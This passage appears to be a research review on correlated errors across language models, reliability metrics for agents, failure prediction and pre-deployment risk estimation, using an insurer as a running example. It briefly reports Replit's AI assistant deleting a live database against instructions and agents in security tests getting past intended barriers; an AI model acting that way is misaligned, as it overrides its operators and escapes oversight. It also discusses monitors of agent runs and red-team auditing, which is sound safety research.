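| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because nobody knows for certain beforehand which model will be best. On the Colombian test, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so a user who had chosen one of those 11 would have done better with the vote.

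Kohli also converts the correlation between errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the models are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. On MNLI, r was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Adding models with the same correlation can never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that another panel of ten models was worth 3.5 votes. Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve it.

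The formula uses only correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each misses one further question alone. In another case, a different pair of models misses each of the first three questions, and nobody misses the fourth. In both cases every model scores 50% and the errors of each pair are uncorrelated, but all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

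When every model gets a question wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition maths problems. All the models failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. On graduate-level science questions, the models all failed on 12.7% when they had to write their own answers. Multiple choice had partly hidden these shared failures. Chen also trained software to choose the right model for each question from a smaller pool, but it captured almost none of the possible gain.

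### Predicting which models will fail together

If a buyer could tell beforehand which models fail independently, panels would be more useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from how 38 models write. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them by file compression:

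distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

C is the size of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined. If two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes and the joined text compresses to 1,500, the distance is 0.5. The more patterns the answers share, the smaller the compressed joined text. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the bytes and measured the distance again, which let them remove the effect of the answers simply using the same characters equally often.

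Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared wrong answers after controlling for accuracy alone.

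A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks, so it is a weak guide for choosing between two particular models. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether a panel chosen this way makes fewer errors.

### Why the errors coincide

Shared training data could produce shared errors, since a mistake that is common online can reach every model. Shared methods could too, because developers use similar designs and reward similar answers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that having the same company or architecture matters, but this can't be the whole explanation, because models that differ in both also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise finds that none of model family, prompt style or training seed (the random starting point) simply explains the shared errors.

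Some of the errors come from flaws in the questions. Among the ten hardest questions on Colombian law, two are about an official resolution that the models weren't given, and one has an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to miss questions where the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". But three or fewer models were right on only 27 of the 305 questions, so flaws like these can't explain most of the errors.

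Wrong answer keys are a particular problem when comparing the best models. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, they cause at most one in 15 of the errors of a model that scores 70%, but up to two in five of the errors of a model that scores 95%. Good models will also tend to share these errors, because they all give the correct answer and are marked wrong. This could explain some of the extra agreement that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models.

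In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities. The questions had no answer options, so a tempting wrong option can't explain the results. The models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even with that tendency removed, their errors on the same question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the official answers, but leaving those questions out changed the shared error by only about 5%.

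It is still hard to tell how much of the overlap in systems' errors comes from shared training data and how much from shared methods. A good experiment would train one design on two separate bodies of text and two designs on the same text, then compare the errors. That would be expensive with large models, and nobody seems to have done it.

### Panels and AI graders

A panel is most likely to help if its members are about equally good and fail on different cases. Chen found that a varied panel did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in mixed committees correlate weakly enough for voting to be effective, a more optimistic conclusion than in most of this work. When many members come from one family, *Hidden Clones* (2026) recommends letting each family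 vote internally first, so that repeated answers from a large family don't outvote the rest.

Letting the members discuss a question is less promising. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Because the members agreed more without becoming noticeably more accurate, the result could mislead anyone who takes agreement as a sign of reliability.

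Shared errors also affect results when AI systems grade other AI systems, which is a common way to test models cheaply. If a grader would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it will mark that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones because it marked some of their right answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each grader against known answers separately for every model it grades. A panel of nine AI graders would still need this check.

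Shared failures can also affect people who never use a model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75^20). When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was an error, but applying to more firms helped suitable applicants much less than it should have.

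Nearly all these comparisons are between systems of one broad kind, or between such systems and people. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) compares two kinds of language model, one that writes text piece by piece and one that only classifies it. The two disagreed about how well products matched searches in 14.2% of cases. No published study seems to compare the errors of a language model with those of a traditional scoring model on the same loan applicants or patients, although both can estimate the same risks. Tieman and Markou note that agents also need separate tests, because memory, tools and messages from other agents could make their failures more or less alike.

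## Whether strange errors become rarer as systems improve

Some strange errors, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", have largely disappeared as models improved. Others have changed form. For example, KataGo learned to withstand ring attacks and then lost to slightly different versions of them.

Some people expect more training or longer reasoning to remove the remaining strange errors. Others expect the errors to move to places where nobody has looked yet, or to persist at a low rate however good the average becomes. Average scores can rise in either case, so a rising benchmark score doesn't show which view is right.

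The best-known support for the second view is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2024. It compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as additions and anagrams. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the larger ones made some errors at every level of difficulty, and there was no level at which people reliably caught them. The newer models were also less likely to decline to answer and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. GPT-4 was among the best models in the study, so the results describe an older generation of models, but later work has revisited both findings.

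### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a system succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k runs = p^k

Researchers write the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. For a system with a 97% success rate, four independent runs give a pass@k of 99.9999% and a pass^k of 88.5%. Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs one good proof and can check it, while pass^k suits a pharmacy that fills the same prescription every month.

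Real failures are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder for a system than others. All three systems below succeed 97% of the time on average:

| How the failures are spread | At least once in four | All four |
|---|---|---|
| A 3% chance of failure on every task | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| A 50% chance on 6% of tasks, none on the rest | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Certain failure on 3% of tasks, none on the rest | 97% | 97% |

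The gap between the two figures therefore shows how much of a system's failure is intermittent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting how often a system succeeds in all k runs, because average accuracy doesn't show how dependable it is over repeated use.

A system can have a low rate of succeeding on all k runs of a task even as its errors become rarer. If the failure rate on every task falls from 3% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one failure in four runs falls from 11.5% to 5.9%. Both figures fall by about half, so the stricter measure makes errors more visible but shows much the same trend.

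### Easy questions in late 2026

Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test from November 2026, applies the stricter measure to questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of 23 basic skills from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising when a leading model got it wrong. The final 544 prompts cover 20 of the skills, including counting objects, simple arithmetic and following a formatting rule.

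Each question also had to be answered wrongly at least once in 20 attempts, four by each of five models. A question that every model had a 2% chance of failing would still have had a 33% chance of passing this filter (1 − 0.98^20). The exam therefore contains some questions that models nearly always get right, but its failure rates are still too high to apply to ordinary questions.

Because of the filter, a rising score on this exam also wouldn't show that strange errors were becoming rarer. The panel consisted of models available in May and June 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the exam is full of questions they got wrong. Newer models would therefore score higher even if strange errors had only moved to other questions.

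The results are more informative about whether errors persist. The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but on average they got everything right in only 85.8% of families. The weakest model got everything right in 18.6% of families, yet it solved nearly 99% of them when one success in four tries was enough. That standard is lenient, since a model that is right half the time on a question has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. Even so, the stronger models differ from the weaker ones mainly in how regularly they succeed, as one would expect if these errors are leftovers. However, none of the 18 was completely reliable, so there is still no range of safe, easy questions, just as there was none in 2024.

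Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in an image in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%. Only those prompts can produce visual errors, so models must have failed them at least roughly twice as often as the text prompts.

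Longer reasoning helped much less with these visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. A model that writes out its steps can catch an arithmetic mistake, but it probably can't recover a detail it missed in the picture. Extra reasoning may therefore remove many text errors, while visual errors seem to need better image processing. If so, visual errors would not be permanent, but they would take longer to disappear.

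People also make mistakes on these questions, so the models' errors, though stranger, may not be more frequent. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and according to Faisal, an original question was included only if at least three of four raters got it right. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% per answer would mean getting all 16 right only 21% of the time. Human errors surely cluster too, so the real figure would be higher. A fair comparison would need people to answer whole families of questions repeatedly, as the models did.

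### Agents over two years of releases

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to see whether reliability had improved over time. The study first appeared in February 2026, and a later version corrects an error in the consistency calculation. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors.

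Their 12 metrics fall under four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether five runs of one task have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness is how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.
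- Safety is how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how serious the violations are.

The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a good average.

Accuracy rose a lot over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they still often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in the next. Most coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

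The better calibration is encouraging after the 2024 finding that newer models gave more plausible wrong answers. But it doesn't directly reverse that finding, because these agents rated their confidence after finishing a task, whereas the earlier study examined whether models declined to answer.

The lack of progress on consistency seems to support the view that errors persist, but it depends partly on the metric:

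outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Here p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of reliability that doesn't depend on ability.

Outcome consistency can stay flat or even fall while agents become much more dependable. Suppose an old agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while a new one always succeeds on 70% and gets four runs out of five right on the other 30%. Accuracy rises from 40% to 94%, and the share of tasks the agent always gets right rises from 40% to 70%, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.81.

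The same arithmetic may explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Small models may also fail the same tasks every time.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measure because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. For outcome consistency, this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time must have a consistency of at least 0.88, but at 75% accuracy the value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

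Many of the tasks are also hard, so failing one once in five tries isn't necessarily strange. The study is fairly good evidence that agents still fail erratically, but weak evidence about failures that would surprise a child.

### Whether errors become less consistent

An agent that fails in a different way each time poses a different problem from one that always makes the same mistake. In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance between the two:

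error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10 and a model always says 12, its squared error is 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it says 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its squared error is still 4, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all questions by the total error.

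They applied this to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, to software repairs, and to questions about risky behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. Multiple-choice answers aren't numbers, so the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Two other versions gave similar results, which suggests the findings don't depend on the choice of formula.

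In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the *same* question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, reduced incoherence. An unusually long attempt may therefore indicate uncertainty or confused reasoning rather than cause the erratic answers.

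Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. They expect the failures of very capable systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

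There is a serious difficulty in using incoherence to track progress. On a pass-or-fail test, let a model succeed in a share p of its runs. The squared error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p × (1 − p), so

error-incoherence = p × (1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On the software-repair measure, a model that goes from never passing an automatic check of its code to passing it 60% of the time becomes more incoherent, from 0 to 0.6. The multiple-choice formula is different, but it could also show incoherence rising as a model goes from always failing a hard question to sometimes getting it right. Rising incoherence on the hardest questions may therefore be a stage on the way to success. This objection does not apply to the comparison of long and short attempts, because accuracy hardly differed between them.

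Hägele and colleagues note that a model can have a lower error rate but higher incoherence. They regard this as useful for comparing models of different ability, but it also means that incoherence doesn't measure whether errors are becoming rarer. Varied behaviour also doesn't prove that a system has no steady aim, since someone can pursue the same goal every day and fail in a different way each time.

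The distinction still matters for fixing errors, because averaging the answers from n independent runs divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. If an error of 0.10 consists of 0.08 variance and 0.02 squared bias, averaging eight runs reduces it to 0.03. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers reduced incoherence. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam solved every family at least once in four tries, so few of their errors are likely to recur on every try, and repetition could probably remove many of the errors. Repetition would not help after an agent has done something irreversible, as when Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

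### What data over time would decide

The best evidence would come from running two kinds of test on every new release. One would be a secret, fixed set of easy tasks, which researchers had chosen without checking which models fail them. In the other, people would spend the same number of hours on each release looking for new failures. The two tests together could separate the possible outcomes:

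| If strange errors | Failures on the fixed set | Time needed to find a new failure |
|---|---|---|
| are leftovers | Fall towards zero | Keeps rising |
| move elsewhere | Fall | Stays about the same |
| persist at a low rate | Level off above zero | Levels off |

Humanity's First Exam comes close to the first test, since 432 of its prompts are private, but some model had already failed each of its questions. A public competition resembles the second test. Until 15 December 2026, participants can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, and Rojas reports that the winning entries should help shape later versions of the exam. If each version keeps only questions that current models fail, scores could stay much the same even as such questions become very hard to find. The number of questions people try before they find a failure would be more informative than the score.

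Researchers would also need to search for errors beyond questions with one right answer. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the exam, but in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that it often can't work out what a user wants, a problem he thought newer models no longer had. This is one person's impression, but a fixed exam would miss this kind of returning error.

The failure rate per task may also change differently from the failure rate per answer, because people give better systems longer tasks, over which small failure rates add up. If the failure rate per step halves while tasks become twice as long, the share of tasks that fail hardly changes. Pan and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the success rates of agents that share a task when they are built on the same model, because such agents tend to fail together.

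## How failures can be anticipated before deployment

An organisation has to learn what it can about a system's remaining strange errors before putting it to work. Suppose an insurer wants a language model to decide a million claims a year. The insurer knows that the model sometimes misreads handwritten dates, and wants to know which claims this will affect. It also knows that the model could pay a claim twice, but this never happened in testing, so the insurer needs to estimate how often it will. The model may also fail in some way that nobody has thought of. These problems need different methods. For example, software that has learned to spot claims with unreadable dates does not help estimate how often double payments will occur.

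### Predicting which cases will fail

An assessor is a model that estimates the chance that another system will succeed on a particular input, before that system answers. Developers train it on the system's past successes and failures. The predictor that Zhou and colleagues built from demand levels is an assessor, and others work from the text of the question. The insurer could use one to send its staff the claims its system may get wrong.

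As Prunty and colleagues argued, a weaker system can be the better one to deploy if its failures are predictable. Suppose one model decides 95% of claims correctly and its errors follow no pattern. A second model decides only 90% correctly, so it makes 100 errors in every 1,000 claims, but an assessor flags 150 claims that contain 90 of those errors. If staff handle the flagged claims, the second model makes 10 errors in the other 850, an error rate of 1.2%. No assessor can get the first model's error rate below 5% this way.

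For this reason, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a system and its assessor as a pair. Its main measure is the share of cases the system can keep with an error rate below a chosen limit. At a 2% limit, the insurer's first model could keep no claims and the second could keep at least 85%.

An assessor can be much smaller than the system it assesses. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small model made it possible to reject almost half of a larger model's failures before running the larger model. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that language models trained to predict their own success predicted it fairly well but struggled to do so on new kinds of task.

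Published results for agents look better than they are. Researchers usually report the chance that a predictor rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Recent figures are often between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how a predictor can reach such a figure without looking at the run at all. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9:

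- There are 10 failed and 10 successful runs, which make 100 pairs.
- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor is right.
- In one pair it is the other way round, so the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are of the same task and get the same rating. Each counts as half.

The result is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the predictor can't tell two runs of the same task apart.

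In real datasets, more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs compare different tasks or different agents. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors using the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping doubtful runs early was worthwhile only when monitors scored at least about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents.

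Assessors can therefore help to decide which tasks to give an agent, but they are poor at warning that a particular run is going wrong. More data of the usual kind may not fix this. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) draws on 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of model and software, but each combination attempted a task only 1.2 times on average. Such data can show which tasks are hard, but they reveal very little about why an agent succeeds on one attempt at a task and fails on another.

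### How well people predict success

Often there is no assessor, and a person decides what to use a system for after trying it a few times. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. They were more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

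These habits can make a stronger model less useful. In one example, a model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics will give it single-variable problems too, and it will get more of its assigned work wrong than the first model does.

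To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to estimate what people would believe, then compared those estimates with the answers of eight models. A model scores higher when people are expected to believe its right answers and disbelieve its wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user willing to rely on a model that is probably right. Wrong answers count far more for a user who wants to be 99% sure, and for that user GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

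The study suggests that people are no better at sensing where a strong model will fail, but not that they will be misled more often. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The two values mean that people's estimated confidence averaged about 62% on GPT-4's wrong answers and about 61% on Alpaca's. Because the score adjusts for the number of wrong answers, it doesn't measure how often people would be misled. If one model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and another gets 60, similar confidence would mislead people about 12 times with the first and 37 times with the second.

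Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models, though related experiments offer an explanation. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that people expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for AI too. ChatGPT's success on 414 school maths problems was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

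In a further experiment, the AI was better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones. Participants made 60 choices between the AI and a person, saw the result each time, and then made a final choice for each kind of problem. Of these participants, 34% still wrongly chose the AI for both. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a "black box", without a name or other humanlike features, only 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

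In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it succeeded. They bid less after seeing more mistakes, but mistakes on easy diagrams lowered the average bid by only about a cent more than mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unhumanlike pattern of errors, such as failing on easy diagrams but not hard ones, if they can see the pattern clearly. If so, telling users where a system fails could help more than making its errors more humanlike.

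### Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

The insurer's tests produced no double payments, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero. If a failure has probability p on each case, n independent tests will all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 10,000 tests produce no failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. Over a million claims, that allows up to 300 double payments. To lower the bound to one in a million, the insurer would need three million tests without a failure, or three years' worth of claims. A single failure in 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

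The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 tests are 100 claims reworded 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the bound could be as high as 3%. Checkers also have to notice the failures, because a double payment that they miss counts as a pass.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test. Instead of recording whether a model misbehaved, they measure the probability that it would if someone sent it the same query again and again. A query can have a probability of one in a million, and a single test would almost certainly miss it. The method has four steps:

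1. Collect queries like those the model will receive, and measure this probability p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. An invented example in which it halves looks like this:

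| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably find no harmful answers, but in a release that handles 100,000 queries, the worst query would produce a harmful answer a tenth of the time. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives general conditions under which the highest scores settle into one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces a straight line. They also assume that queries in testing and in use come from the same source, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it.

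The tests mostly used requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, with Claude models from 2024. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. But the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

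The experiments mainly measured the chance of one particular wording, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller and more realistic trial, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The tests extended to at most a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, whereas a popular chatbot handles billions. The insurer could use the method to see that double payments are becoming likely before any occur, but could not safely rely on it to promise a precise rate.

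### Finding failures nobody has listed

Both kinds of estimate concern failures that somebody has already described. One way to find others is to pay people to look for them. In *Beat the Machine*, Josh Attenberg and colleagues asked online workers to find web pages that an automatic classifier would get wrong, and paid them more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. An organisation is least likely to find confident errors by itself, since it usually checks only doubtful cases. A search like this shows that a failure exists, but not how common it is, because the workers deliberately choose unusual cases.

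Engineers have more systematic methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice and what would limit the damage. Pan and colleagues adapt this to AI. One of their entries, for the failure of an outside tool, lists timeouts and changes to the tool's interface as typical causes, a jump in tool errors and unusually long runs as warning signs, and a switch that cuts the tool off as one remedy. They also recommend provoking failures by feeding an agent corrupted memories or faulty tool results, because random testing may rarely reach the most dangerous conditions.

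A part-by-part analysis can miss harm that arises when every part seems to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits such cases because it starts from the harm and works back through the decisions that control the system. For each decision, the team asks whether harm could follow if it:

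- isn't made when it is needed
- is made when it shouldn't be
- comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops too soon or continues too long

For the insurer's payment decision, the second question leads directly to double payments, whatever their cause.

Other AI models can do much of the searching for failures. In automated auditing, one model invents situations and talks to the system under test, and another usually grades the results. This is far cheaper than paying people, but the grader may miss the same problems as the tested system. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive Claude model for writing harmful requests. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. They also note that an intensive search can find failures too rare to matter in use while missing common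 ones elsewhere.

When a new model replaces an old one, the insurer can run both on the same past claims and read only the claims where the outputs differ. If they differ on 2% of 100,000 claims, staff have 2,000 to read. Some differences will be random, so it helps to run the old model twice and see how often its own outputs differ. The comparison can't reveal errors that both models make, and related models share many errors.

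| Method | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people | Confident errors | Errors people wouldn't think to try |
| FMEA | Failures of single parts | Harm when every part works |
| STPA | Harmful decisions and bad timing | Odd errors on particular inputs |
| Automated auditing | Errors that need many attempts to find | Errors the grader doesn't recognise |
| Comparison with the old model | New errors after an update | Errors both models make |

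No published study seems to have tried all five methods on the same system, so the table is based on how the methods work rather than on a measured comparison.

### Whether novel failures can be anticipated at all

An organisation can know some things about a novel failure without being able to describe it. A sceptic can object that novel failures can't be anticipated by definition, because a failure is no longer novel once somebody has listed it, but this only rules out describing the failure in advance.

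Test results can be used to estimate how often new kinds of failure will turn up. Suppose a trial produces 200 failures, and 12 of them are the only example of their kind. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as 12 / 200, or 6%. The rule of three also covers failures that nobody listed in advance, if the checkers count every bad outcome, whatever caused it. Both estimates require that future cases resemble the tests.

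An organisation can also limit the damage from a failure without knowing its cause. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, so a cap on severity also caps the risk, even when the probability is unknown. Suppose the insurer's payment software releases at most £500,000 a day on the model's decisions, and staff review the payments every evening. An unforeseen failure can then cost at most £500,000 in wrong payments before staff have a chance to notice it. A limit on each claim alone wouldn't achieve this, because the model could repeat one small error thousands of times.

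Such a limit has to be outside the model's control. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more authority than an untrusted computer account and having a separate program check each action. They also describe security tests in which agents got past the intended barriers and affected real systems, so the barriers need testing too.

Limits on a model's actions don't prevent harms that nobody thought to limit. For example, capping the payments an insurer's model can make doesn't protect a customer whose valid claim it refuses. To cover that, the insurer would have to let the model approve claims but leave refusals to staff. Limits on actions also do little when the harm comes from what people do with an answer, as when Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The insurer therefore needs to foresee who could be hurt and how, but not every way the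 model could go wrong, which is usually a much longer list.

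## What judgement is and how it can be tested

An insurer that limits how much its model can pay out still relies on the model's judgement about which claims to approve and which to pass to staff. People disagree about whether a computer can have judgement. Some hold that judgement is how well someone decides under uncertainty, so scoring enough decisions will measure it. Others hold that it also requires being committed to the world and answerable for the decision, and that calculation lacks both.

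### Judgement as the quality of decisions

A score for judgement has to separate good decisions from lucky outcomes. Suppose a lender earns £500 if a borrower repays a loan of £10,000, and loses the £10,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending pays on average when the chance of default is below about 4.8% (500/10,500). Making a loan with a 2% chance of default is therefore a good decision even if the borrower defaults. A loan with a 20% chance of default loses £1,600 on average, but the borrower still repays four times in five, and ten such loans have an 11% chance of all being repaid. Scoring by outcomes therefore requires many decisions. With only a few, it is fairer to judge each decision by what the lender knew at the time.

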